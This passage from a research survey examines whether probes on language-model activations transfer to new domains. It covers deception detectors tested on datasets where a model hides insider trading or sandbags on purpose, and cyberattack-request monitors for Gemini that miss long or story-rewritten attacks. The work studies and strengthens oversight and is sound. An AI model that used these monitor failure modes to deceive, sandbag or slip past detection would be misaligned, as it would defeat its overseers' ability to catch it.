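In the comparisons so far, an algorithm chose the features. Marks, an interpretability researcher who commented on the Google DeepMind results, argues that this is not a good test of SAEs. Even if an SAE split a model's activations perfectly into concepts, he argues, a classifier limited to a few of them might transfer no better than a linear probe. He thinks Smith and colleagues tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on few concepts. In his view, a fairer test would have people read the feature descriptions and decide which features a classifier may use.

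A member of the Google DeepMind team replied that people care about detecting harmful intent, and that it still counts against SAEs if linear probes succeed at this task where SAEs fail. They would not have worried if the SAE had done only slightly worse than the probe, but the gap suggested to them that the SAE had not found the right concepts.

Marks and colleagues had proposed this use of human judgement in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). Their method, SHIFT, finds the SAE features that most affect a classifier's output. A person marks those that look irrelevant to the task, and SHIFT sets them to zero whenever the classifier runs. A developer can then refit the classifier on the same training data with those features still removed.

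The test used short biographies of nurses and professors. Gender predicted profession perfectly in the training data and not at all in the test data. A linear probe on Pythia-70M largely learned gender and reached 63% test accuracy. SHIFT with refitting raised this to 93%, about the same as a probe trained on data without the correlation. SHIFT needs only a person who recognises that gender is irrelevant, whereas refitting the last layer, as in the earlier experiment with birds, needs labelled examples that break the correlation.

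Later experiments by other researchers asked how much of this depended on the SAEs. They removed only some of the features, or deleted gendered words such as "she", "his" and "Mr" from the training texts and trained an ordinary probe:

| Method | Test accuracy | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all 55 features, no refitting | 88.5% | 76% |
| Remove only the 10 at the model's input layer | 85.6% | 72.3% |
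| Remove only the 45 from later parts of the model | 84% | 58.5% |
| Delete gendered words, probe at layer 4 | 86.5% | not reported |
| Delete gendered words, probe at layer 1 | 93.7% | 89.2% |

The groups are the four combinations of gender and profession. At the input layer, the model has not yet combined words with their context, so its features can represent little more than individual words. Removing ten of these features achieved nearly as much as removing all 55. Deleting the words themselves from the text matched the full method at layer 1, but at layer 4, where SHIFT's own probe was, it scored about 6 points lower than SHIFT with refitting. A developer without balanced data might not have known layer 1 was the better choice.

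The biographies are therefore too easy a test, since deleting a short list of words removes most of the spurious information. SHIFT could still help with the many spurious concepts that have no such list. In Marks's example, a model may give either the answer it represents as correct or the answer it predicts a person would consider correct. If both fit all the available labels, deleting words cannot separate them, but removing a feature could, provided that the SAE has one for the unwanted concept and someone recognises it. Marks stands by this argument, though the success of word deletion makes him less confident that SHIFT will work on complicated cases. Another participant in the discussion doubted that this situation will arise often, because developers willing to work on interpretability could collect better data instead.

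Kantamneni and colleagues tried a similar approach on three of their shifted datasets, with a language model in place of the human judge. OpenAI's o1 read descriptions of eight SAE features and ranked them by relevance, with instructions to put likely spurious ones last. Keeping only the top feature raised OOD AUROC by 0.024 for the "living room" task and by 0.052 for an entailment task. For the third task, recognising politicians, the researchers concluded that the classifier needed all eight features. Even where this selection helped, it recovered only a small part of what the classifiers had lost under the shift, so spurious features were evidently not the main problem. In the "living room" task, the most relevant feature was the one that failed in French.

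### Ordinary probes also expose spurious features

Reading a classifier's features can also reveal faults in a dataset before anyone deploys the classifier. When Smith and colleagues looked at the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts, one of the strongest responded to question marks, because the harmless dataset included questions and the harmful one had only instructions. They corrected this and other formatting differences, which they doubt they would have noticed with linear probes alone.

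Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar fault in a dataset for distinguishing human writing from ChatGPT's. A single SAE feature had an AUROC of 0.82 but responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. To see whether an ordinary probe could have revealed this, the researchers ran the logistic regression classifier on 2.8 million tokens of general text. The tokens it scored highest were also punctuation marks.

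The same thing happened with CoLA, a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The predictions of an SAE feature for ungrammatical text differed from many of the labels and were often right. In a random sample, about a quarter of the labels were wrong according to the majority vote of three large language models. Logistic regression on the raw activations also picked out mislabelled sentences, but on the examples with wrong labels, the single SAE feature matched the corrected labels considerably more often, possibly because a classifier with one feature has less capacity to learn the labelling errors.

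SAEs still have some practical advantages for this kind of inspection. Public websites describe their features, and a classifier built on several features can show several faults separately, whereas a linear probe combines everything it has learned into one score. Smith and colleagues add that the SAE need not belong to the model a developer plans to use. Because the fault is in the data, a developer can look for it with a small model's published SAEs and then train the actual classifier on a larger model.

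## Can one tell in advance which directions in a language model will transfer?

A linear probe classifies inputs using one direction in a model's activation space. Many directions usually separate the two classes in the source data, but some no longer do so in a new domain. A developer who could identify the stable directions in advance could restrict the probe to them. Sparse autoencoders provide candidate directions, but probes that use their features have not consistently outperformed plain linear probes. Principal component analysis provides another set of candidates with very little compute.

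### Principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) takes the activations for a collection of texts and finds the direction along which they vary most, called the first principal component. Each later component is the direction with the most remaining variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. Each text gets one number per component, its position along that direction. If two activations always rise and fall together, a single component captures both.

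PCA uses no labels, so a component can have high variance without helping to detect the property of interest. It might reflect the length or tone of the texts.

### An oracle search for components that transfer

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tested whether some principal components transfer better than others. They start from an observation that they credit to Kirch and colleagues (2026), that probes which look strong in-distribution are sometimes unreliable out of distribution. Their probes detect deceptive responses by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta. GPT-4o labelled the responses, and the researchers dropped the ambiguous ones:

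| Dataset | Situation | Honest | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roleplaying (source) | A simple scenario gives the model an opportunity to lie | 59 | 172 |
| Insider Trading Report | As a trader, the model decides whether to admit that it used insider information | 194 | 61 |
| Insider Trading Confirm | After hiding this, the model must confirm that it used none | 38 | 84 |
| Sandbagging | The model has instructions to do badly on some tasks on purpose | 375 | 246 |

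A logistic regression was trained on Roleplaying, using the full layer 15 activations averaged over all tokens in each response. Its AUROC was 0.706 on Insider Trading Report, 0.874 on Insider Trading Confirm and 0.606 on Sandbagging.

Probes trained and tested on each target using only the first 100 principal components of the Roleplaying activations reached 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869. These components therefore contain the information needed for every target, but the source-trained probe combines it in a way that does not transfer.

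To find out whether source data could produce a better probe, the researchers ran a greedy search over components. The search starts with no components. At each step, it tries adding each remaining component, fits a probe on the source data, and keeps the component that most improves AUROC on the target. It stops when no addition improves AUROC by more than 0.001. The probe's weights come only from source data, but the search uses target labels to choose the components, so this is oracle selection. The researchers selected components on four-fifths of the target examples and measured AUROC on the rest, so that chance fits to the selection examples would not inflate the result.

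The search kept 15 components on average for Insider Trading Report, 8 for Insider Trading Confirm and 14 for Sandbagging. AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.929 on Insider Trading Report and from 0.606 to 0.832 on Sandbagging, closing 97% and 86% of the gap to probes trained on the target data. Refitting the last layer had a similar effect for the bird photos.

### Weights and variance do not identify them

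A developer without target labels needs another way to predict which components will transfer. One candidate is the size of a component's weight in the source probe, adjusted for how much the component varies. Yoo and Skapars ranked components by this measure, kept as many of the top ones as the oracle had kept, and retrained on the source. The resulting probes transferred only about as well as the full probe.

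Ranking components by their weights in a target-trained probe also failed, even though it uses target labels. It did well on Insider Trading Report, worse than the oracle on Insider Trading Confirm, and worse than chance (AUROC below 0.5) on Sandbagging. It can do worse than chance because the final probe still takes its weights from the source. For example, deceptive responses might score high on a component in the source and low on it in the target. The component would separate the classes well in both domains, so ranking by target weight would put it near the top, but the source-trained probe would use it with the wrong sign. A component therefore helps only if it predicts the label in the same direction in both domains.

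The rankings select few of the same components as the oracle. The ranking by target weight shares 4 of 13 components with the oracle on Insider Trading Report, 1 of 7 on Insider Trading Confirm and 4 of 14 on Sandbagging. The source probe gives its largest weights mostly to components with high variance, and ten of its top fifteen are among the first twelve components. The oracle's selection includes only the sixth and ninth of those twelve for Insider Trading Report, only the ninth for Sandbagging and none for Insider Trading Confirm.

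A component's variance is no better a guide to whether it will transfer. A probe trained on the highest-variance components, using the same number as the oracle, matched the oracle only on Insider Trading Confirm, where the full probe already transferred well. It did much worse than the oracle on the two harder targets.

Vision models also show that a direction can be useful without accounting for much of the variance. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) used linear probes to read the positions of people and animals in drawings from the features of DINOv3, an image network. The correlation between predicted and true positions was 0.91, although the positions accounted for only about 28% of the variance in the features. The researchers warn that measures based on variance give too little weight to properties that a network represents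 along low-variance directions. On drawings of the same kind of scene in another style, the correlation fell to 0.65, compared with a fall from 0.51 to 0.23 for an untrained copy of the network. Training had produced directions that partly transfer to another style, but the researchers could measure this only by testing on that style.

### Asking a language model to choose

Yoo and Skapars found one method that partly works without target data. For each of the 100 components, they took the eight source examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest. GPT-5-mini read these, described how the two groups differed, and rated from 1 to 10 how useful the direction would be for detecting deception elsewhere. They instructed it to give low scores to surface cues and task-specific wording.

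No component scored above 6. The researchers ran the rating twice and kept the 19 components that scored 6 both times. One highly rated component contrasts denying or deflecting with giving details, and another detects hedged, defensive wording typical of public relations. Of the five components with the largest source weights, four scored only 3 or 4. GPT-5-mini described them as responding to cues such as an explicit "No" or a forceful style.

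A probe on the 19 selected components, trained on Roleplaying, gave these results on the two harder targets:

| Probe | Insider Trading Report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All activations, trained on source | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 components chosen by GPT-5-mini, trained on source | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components chosen by the oracle, trained on source | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| First 100 components, trained on target | 0.936 | 0.869 |

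The share of the gap between the full probe and the oracle that this selection closed is

$$\frac{0.881-0.706}{0.929-0.706}=\frac{0.175}{0.223}\approx 78\%,\qquad \frac{0.662-0.606}{0.832-0.606}=\frac{0.056}{0.226}\approx 25\%.$$

On Insider Trading Confirm, almost every selection did about equally well, so that target says little about the method.

### How much the three targets can show

The gain on Insider Trading Report is large. The gain on Sandbagging is not much larger than the uncertainty in either AUROC, which a standard approximation puts at roughly ±0.045 for this number of examples. Both gains come from one layer of one model and one source dataset with only 59 honest responses, and the researchers acknowledge this limitation.

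The comparison also lacks an obvious baseline, 19 components drawn at random. Yoo and Skapars compared their selection with the 19 components of highest variance and with the 81 that GPT-5-mini did not select. Both sets contain most of the components that the source probe relies on and that transfer badly. Eleven of the fifteen with the largest source weights are among the first 19 by variance, and at least four of the top five are among the unselected 81. A random set of 19 would contain about three of the fifteen on average, so it might also beat the full probe simply by leaving out most of the harmful components. Without this control, one can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the judge's understanding of deception.

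There is also reason to doubt that the oracle found one set of directions for deception in general. Its three sets, each chosen using all the labels of one target, have no component in common. Five components appear in two of the sets, but about four would do so if sets of the same sizes were drawn at random from the 100 components. The oracle results therefore show that each target has a suitable set, but not that one set works on all of them. GPT-5-mini gave its highest score to 19 components, including three of the five shared ones. A random choice of 19 would include about one of the five on average, and three or more about 5% of the time, so this is mild evidence that GPT-5-mini's descriptions capture something useful.

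A stronger test would keep the rating procedure fixed, apply it to several new source datasets and targets, and compare its selections with many random selections of the same size.

### Compact features for detecting wrong answers

The choice of features can also matter when no one selects individual directions. In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied probes that predict whether a language model's answer is correct. Earlier work had changed the features, the training data and the kind of probe all at once, so they varied each separately. They compared 19 kinds of feature on five language models and seven datasets of short-answer, yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions.

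Within a dataset, simple linear probes on the activations or on attention patterns were hard to beat. Attention patterns record how much weight a model gives to earlier tokens when it produces the next one. About 128 to 256 labelled examples were enough for a useful probe. Transfer to another dataset lowered performance, and transfer to another format lowered it more. The lead of the activations and attention patterns then narrowed considerably, while several more compact features kept more of their performance:

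- Top-m probability consists of the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each step, averaged over the answer.
- Internal variance consists of three numbers. Two measure how much the model's representation of the answer differs between layers, and the third measures how uncertain the model is about its next token.

A probe trained on thousands of activations can learn the topic or wording of a dataset, which a probe trained on three numbers can hardly do. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan's proficiency probes lost most of their advantage over three simple text counts in the same way. More flexible probes, such as small neural networks, did better on some of the weaker features within a dataset but generally transferred worse.

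Srey and colleagues also tested a harder shift. They trained probes on all seven datasets together, then used them to check individual claims in longer texts that the models wrote about people, cities, films and other subjects. They compared the probes with scores that need no training, such as the average probability of the most likely token.

Neither the probes on compact features nor the untrained scores were consistently better. With Qwen-3-8B, the probes were among the strongest methods on average, but with Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B, the untrained scores were often as good or better. For several combinations of feature and subject, the probes were close to chance. The untrained scores are therefore still a serious baseline for a developer who has no labels from the new domain. The dataset-transfer results come from a single training run, so small differences in the ranking of features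 may not be reliable.

### New topics in an old format

A probe can appear to have found a general direction because the test domains differ only in topic. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, trained linear probes to tell a small chat model's lies from its honest answers. The model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and the test used 12 facts each from geography, science and history. A probe trained on any one domain had an AUROC of 1.0 on each of the other two.

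All the lies came from the same roleplay prompt, which invites the model to play a fiction game, while the honest answers came from short, direct questions. A rule that checks the prompt for the fiction game would also have an AUROC of 1.0 in all three domains, without using any information about the model's honesty. Nyoma acknowledges that the probe may have learned to detect the template.

A later experiment in the same paper changes the template to a bluffing game, in which the model has to make the user believe something false. It also moves probes between three families of language model. Activations from different families are not directly comparable, so Nyoma describes each one by its similarity to the activations for 48 fixed prompts. The probes' average AUROC was 0.933 when only the family changed, 0.873 when only the template changed, and 0.821 when both changed. The probes partly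 transfer between the two kinds of lie, but much less well than one would expect from the test on new topics.

Prompt length is another possible cue, because the lie prompts were longer. Nyoma padded the honest prompts with neutral filler to the same length. The transfer AUROC between Qwen and SmolLM2, a small model based on the Llama architecture, stayed at 0.87 to 0.90, but when transferring one way between Qwen and Microsoft's Phi-3, it fell from 0.96 to nearly zero. The filler changed Phi-3's activations unusually strongly, so this drop may be a side effect of the padding. The drop still shows that a nearly perfect AUROC can depend on a detail unrelated to lying.

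Even the form of a sentence can affect whether a direction transfers. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Levinstein and Herrmann that probes trained to recognise true statements can fail when the statements contain a negation. A negated statement can have the same topic as the original, so a test on new topics would not reveal this failure.

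### Foreseeing a failure from how the probe works

Some failures can be predicted from how a probe combines tokens. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes for Google's Gemini models that were trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training prompts were short, but users can send prompts of up to about a million tokens, such as a large codebase that contains a harmful request.

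A common type of linear probe averages its scores over all tokens. Suppose that a positive average raises an alarm, and that a harmful request has 50 tokens scoring +4 each. The request alone averages +4, but among 950 harmless tokens scoring −0.5 each, the average falls to −0.275 and the probe misses it. Using the highest score instead of the average solves this problem but causes more false alarms on long prompts. If one harmless token in 100,000 scores too high, a prompt of 1,000 harmless tokens causes a false alarm about 1% of the time, and one of 900,000 almost always does.

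The measured error rates follow this pattern. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight most, and the rolling version does this within windows of ten neighbouring tokens and takes the highest window:

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
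| Attention probe, highest score at test time | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Rolling attention probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked directly | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

All the classifiers miss between 8% and 14% of short attacks, which most resemble the training data, but the share of long attacks they miss ranges from none to nearly all. One could have predicted this variation from the averaging step, but not from the error on short prompts.

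The rolling probe handles long prompts almost as well as the attention probe trained on them, which cost 22 times as much to train. But no classifier was best on every shift. The rolling probe missed 42.5% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, compared with 35.5% for the attention probe trained on long prompts and 20.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Flash, when prompted directly, also had the lowest overall error, but it cost far more per prompt.

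Kramár and colleagues also tested whether validation data can identify the runs that will transfer. They trained each kind of probe with 100 random seeds and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. This lowered the test loss by a median of 0.003 compared with the seed of median validation loss, while changing from the averaging linear probe to the best design lowered it by 0.039. The best seed on the test data was often much better than the one they had chosen, so training had produced good probes that the validation loss did not identify.

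### Forecasting how fine-tuning changes a whole model

Researchers also forecast the effects of fine-tuning, which is further training of a language model on a particular task. Fine-tuning often lowers the model's accuracy on other tasks. These forecasts are about how the whole model's answers will change, and do not show whether a probe or any other fixed classifier will transfer.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, propose a score that a developer can compute before any fine-tuning. It relies on the similarity between training a model on worked examples and merely placing a few of them in the prompt. The method first runs the model on training questions with and without two worked answers in front of them, and finds the set $D$ of the 100 SAE features that change most. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on mathematics, 57 of these 100 were also among the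 100 features that the training changed most. The score for a domain $T$ is then the average total strength of these features on its questions:

$$\text{score}(T)=\mathbb{E}_{x\in T}\sum_{j\in D} z_j(x).$$

A variant measures how much the same features change when five worked examples from that domain are placed before the input. A high score predicts a large change in accuracy in that domain.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 817 mathematics problems and measured the change in accuracy on domains of MMLU-Pro, a collection of exam questions. The correlations between score and size of change were:

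| Model | Feature strength | Change with worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Gemma2-9B | 0.60 | 0.77 |

The conference abstract of *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (ICLR 2026) reports correlations above 0.75. This holds for the variant with worked examples, but not for feature strength in two of the models.

For Qwen2.5-7B, the score had a correlation of 0.79. The correlation was 0.03 for predictions from the raw activations, 0.08 for predictions from all SAE features, and 0.11 for the similarity between the training data and the domain. Comparing the model's activations before and after fine-tuning gave 0.61, but this method needs the fine-tuned model. The SAE is therefore useful here in a way it was not for most classifiers, because it helps isolate the few features that training will change.

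The correlations are based on few data points. The researchers kept only the domains whose accuracy changed most and least, which tends to raise a correlation. A correlation of 0.5 over all 14 domains would rise to about 0.6 if they kept only the four largest and four smallest changes. A single domain can also strongly affect the result. Gemma's accuracy fell by 9.3 points in engineering and 3.7 in computer science, and changed by no more than about 2 points in any other domain. The researchers also did not compare their predictions with a simple baseline, such as a person's guess at how much calculation each subject involves. Qwen's accuracy fell most in engineering, chemistry and physics, and hardly changed in law and history.

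The score predicts how much accuracy will change, but not whether it will rise or fall. This limitation mattered little in these tests because accuracy fell in nearly every domain. The score worked poorly for reinforcement learning, where the model learns from rewards instead of worked answers. The correlation became strong only when the researchers used the features that had changed during training, which a developer can't know beforehand.

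Linear probes can also help predict how well a model will generalise from fine-tuning. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, relabelled facts that a model already knew. For example, one could teach a model to answer "otter" for some European countries and "heron" for some Asian ones, without mentioning continents, and then test whether it answers "otter" for a European country left out of training. Across 70 relations, the models generalised better when a linear probe could easily read the original relation from the activations before fine-tuning. The correlation was between 0.87 and 0.92 in each of eleven models. How easily a probe could read the relation mattered more than whether the model could recall the facts. But the held-out subjects belong to the same relation as the training subjects, so this result does not show that a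 probe that works well in one domain will work in another.

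## How should a claim to predict transfer be tested?

A forecast of transfer can look good because of the way someone tested it. The following procedure works for one's own forecast and, with some reading of appendices, for a published one:

1. Write the forecast down before looking at any target labels, along with the result that would count as a failure.
2. Hold out whole domains, not examples.
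3. Compare with baselines fixed in advance: all the features, equally many random features, the features most correlated with the label in the source, and ID accuracy alone.
4. Give the baselines the same tuning, data and computing time as the method.
5. Report every target, and count independent domains, not examples, as the sample size.

### Fixing the forecast first

Target labels can leak into a forecast without anyone training on them. Kwon, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Good Rankings, Poor Choices?*, examined methods that predict which of 43 vision-language models will be most accurate on a new task, using only a description of the task and the models' results on other tasks. In two earlier methods, the ranking model was trained without the target task, but its input features were chosen by performance on all the tasks, including the target. Both methods also used ImageNet accuracy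 as an input, although ImageNet was one of the targets. Removing both leaks lowered both methods' ranking scores.

Zaveri set a good example by freezing a selection rule before testing it on 14 new domains. The rule won on five targets and lost on three when it chose a setting ranked second to eighth by pooled validation accuracy, and it lost on all six targets where it chose a lower-ranked setting. These results suggested considering only the top eight settings instead of the top 16, so Zaveri rightly says that this change would need a fresh test.

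### Holding out whole domains

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, combined 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts and trained linear probes to tell the two apart. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 with random splits, where each dataset supplied both training and test prompts, but only 0.912 when each dataset was held out in turn. Six of the datasets were entirely malicious and five entirely harmless, so a probe could label their prompts by recognising the dataset. But accuracy also fell by 1.2 to 25.4 points on datasets that contained both kinds of prompt.

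A leaky split can also hide which method is better. In *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026), a nearest-neighbour lookup scored 87.5% and a fine-tuned transformer 87.1% under a naive random split. Someone who saw only those figures would conclude that the transformer was not worth using, but stricter splits showed a larger gap between the two methods.

The held-out domains should differ from the training domains in the same way that the real target will. *Protocol before progress* (2026), a paper on predicting ships' paths, found that testing on a later period was not a reliable substitute for testing in a new region. Similarly, a hospital chain that plans to expand abroad learns little from testing its classifier on later patients at its existing sites.

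### What each baseline rules out

If using all the features together gives the same accuracy as using the selected ones, the selection did not improve accuracy. If random sets of the same size do as well, any gain came from using fewer features. A single random set may do well or badly by chance, so it is better to draw a hundred and count how many match the selector's accuracy. Comparing an elaborate selector with the simplest one, which picks the features most correlated with the source label, shows whether the elaboration helps.

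Forecasts about whole classifiers should be compared with accuracy on known domains, a baseline that can be hard to beat. Over 22 target tasks, Kwon and colleagues found that choosing the model with the highest average accuracy on the other tasks gave lower average regret (the accuracy lost by not using the best model) than the earlier learned methods. Their refinement of this baseline, which gives more weight to tasks similar to the target, had even lower regret.

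Regret matters more than rank correlation to a developer who will deploy only one classifier, and a ranking method with a higher correlation can also have higher regret. On the eight tasks that Zaveri used for development, ranking settings by their mean accuracy on held-out source domains gave an average correlation of 0.82 with target accuracy. Subtracting a penalty for variation between domains lowered the correlation to 0.75. Yet the top-ranked setting was on average 2.1 points worse than the best setting without the penalty, and only 1.2 points worse with it.

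### Equal effort for the baselines

*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels, shows how such choices can change a conclusion. They write that they wanted SAEs to win and that promising first results repeatedly misled them. SAE classifiers seemed to win on some very noisy datasets when the researchers compared the highest test AUROCs. But when they chose the method by validation AUROC, they could not reliably identify the better one, and they concluded that the earlier wins were probably luck.

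Stronger baselines removed other gains. SAE classifiers lost most of their advantage from reading a whole text once an ordinary probe could do the same. Logistic regression also revealed spurious features that had seemed visible only with an SAE. The researchers concluded that SAE classifiers did not consistently beat the baselines.

Validation cannot reliably show which classifier to choose if the validation data are unlike the target data. In the experiments on wrong labels and shifted data, the researchers therefore compared one SAE classifier with one logistic regression.

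Researchers should put as much effort into the method under test as into the baselines. A commenter on the post objected that every task used the same layer of the language model, which the researchers had picked because the ordinary probes did best there. For some tasks, SAE features might be better at another layer. Someone who replied doubted that this would make a big difference but accepted the point in principle.

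A comparison can reverse if only one method's settings are chosen using target data. In *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, one network scored 1.03 points below plain training when the saved version was chosen using source data, and 2.80 points above it when the version was chosen from the same training runs using target data. *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for similar sensor data, does not consider such oracle selection a valid way to compare methods, but the practice persists. *PEER pressure* (2025) followed earlier work in tuning its settings on the target test set, then repeated the comparison with validation data made from the source. Its method still did better. A repeat with source validation data is worth looking for in other papers that tune on the target.

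A fair test should also give each method the same computing time. Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, audited their own program, which searches for a good model for any table of data. It had beaten two established programs on 59.4% of the datasets they re-examined, but it had picked its model by test score and had typically run for 120 seconds when the limit was 60. After they corrected both faults, it won on 34.3%. Picking by test score explained only 4.8 points of the fall in its win rate, and unequal computing time explained most of the rest.

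### Why domains are the sample size

Suppose that a method's true gain over a baseline differs from domain to domain with a standard deviation of $\tau$, and that measuring it in one domain adds an error with standard deviation $s$. The average gain over $D$ independent domains then has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2+s^2}{D}} .$$

More examples per domain reduce $s$ but not $\tau$. Suppose $\tau$ is 3 points and the two classifiers disagree on 10% of examples. With 1,000 examples in each of four domains, $s$ is about 1 point and the standard error is 1.58 points. Using ten times as many examples per domain would reduce the standard error only to 1.51 points, whereas adding four more domains instead would reduce it to 1.12.

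Winning on every one of a few targets is therefore weak evidence. If two methods are equally good and the four targets are independent, a given method wins on all four with probability $(1/2)^4=1/16$, however many examples each target has. It is also easy to rank a few models correctly by luck. Five models can be ordered in $5!=120$ ways, so an uninformative score ranks them perfectly once in 120 times. A researcher who tries ten independent scores of this kind has about an 8% chance that at least one ranks the models perfectly.

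Repeating training with different seeds doesn't add domains. Zaveri trained each chosen setting with five seeds on 14 targets, and points out that the 70 results are not independent observations. Even the 14 targets may not be fully independent, because in the usual design each target is also a source for the others. Datasets can also overlap. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of research on a method for rare classes, counted 775 benchmark datasets but only 491 separate sources, since many were versions of the same data. In papers that tested several versions of one source, a method's lead tended to be similar in size across them.

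Testing on a small sample of domains can also miss real gains. According to *Auxiliary uncertainty signals for LLM-assisted systematic review screening* (2026), a common paired test on eight datasets has an 80% chance of detecting an average gain about 1.05 times the gain's standard deviation across datasets. If that standard deviation is 3 points, the average gain must be about 3.2 points to have the same chance of being detected.

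### The cost of picking the winner afterwards

Suppose that 20 selectors are equally good, and that their measured accuracies vary around the true value with a standard deviation of 3 points, independently and along a bell curve. Someone who reports the best of them will on average overstate its accuracy by

$$3\times \mathbb{E}\big[\max(Z_1,\dots,Z_{20})\big]\approx 3\times 1.87\approx 5.6\ \text{points},$$

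where each $Z_i$ is an independent draw from the standard bell curve. The factor 1.87 follows from a table in Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*. With two selectors the overstatement is 1.7 points, with five 3.5, and with fifty 6.7.

The overstatement is smaller if all the selectors are scored on the same test examples, because an unusually easy test set raises every score without changing which is highest. If the errors have a correlation of 0.75, the overstatement halves to 2.8 points. Zhang and Zhao measured an overstatement of only 0.27 points in their program, about a fifth of the value predicted by a formula that ignores the shared examples.

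*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) reports a larger effect. Across 2,047 tabular datasets, picking the best of ten configurations by test score raised AUROC by an average of 0.040 over picking one at random. Part of this gain exists because some configurations really are better. But the gain was still 0.039 in samples of 10,000 rows, where luck should matter much less.

Public rankings of language models have the same problem. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that selection inflated the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, by 0.9 points. The record rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

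Researchers should choose a predictor of transfer on some domains and report its results on others. Holding back examples from the same target, as in the greedy search for principal components, removes chance fits to particular examples, but the choice still uses that target's labels.

### An invented claim, audited

Suppose a paper presents a feature selector that "finds the features that transfer". It keeps 20 of 200 columns of patient data. Classifiers trained on those 20 average 81% accuracy at new hospitals, compared with 74% for classifiers trained on all 200. They do better on all 12 test sets, which would have a 1 in 4,096 chance of happening if the two sets of features were equally good. The paper also reports that a "stability score" ranked five classifiers perfectly at hospital A.

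The 12 test sets come from four hospitals in three years, and each hospital's results hardly change from year to year. There are therefore effectively only four targets, and a method with even odds of success on each would succeed on all four with probability 1/16.

The appendix lists 20 versions of the selector, and the headline figure belongs to the version with the highest accuracy at the target hospitals. An auditor instead chooses the version that does best on held-out source hospitals, and its average at the targets is 78%. The classifier with all the features had used default settings. With the same tuning as the selector's classifiers, it rises from 74% to 76.5%. The auditor then adds the missing baselines:

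| Hospital | Selector, as published | Selector, chosen on source | All features, tuned | 20 most correlated | 20 random, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 80% | 77% | 79% | 74% |
| B | 79% | 76% | 77% | 76% | 73% |
| C | 80% | 77% | 76% | 78% | 74% |
| D | 81% | 79% | 76% | 77% | 75% |
| Average | 81% | 78% | 76.5% | 77.5% | 74% |

The selector's lead over using all the features has fallen from 7 points to 1.5, with a 95% interval from −1.5 to +4.5, and at hospital B it does worse than using them all. Its lead over the 20 most correlated features is 0.5 points, with an interval from −1.6 to +2.6. Only two of 100 random sets average 78% or more, so the selector chooses better than chance, but choosing features by simple correlation works about as well.

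The perfect ranking is also weak evidence. The paper tested ten scores, so there was about an 8% chance that at least one would rank the classifiers perfectly even if all ten were uninformative and independent. ID accuracy also ranks the best classifier first, so the stability score would not have helped a hospital that needs only one classifier.

The results do show that 20 columns predict about as well as 200 at these four hospitals, which is useful to anyone who has to collect the data by hand. Supporting the larger claim would require freezing one version of the selector and testing it at new hospitals. If the selector's true lead over using all the features is 1.5 points and varies between hospitals as much as it did here, the test would need about 15 new hospitals for an 80% chance of detecting that lead.
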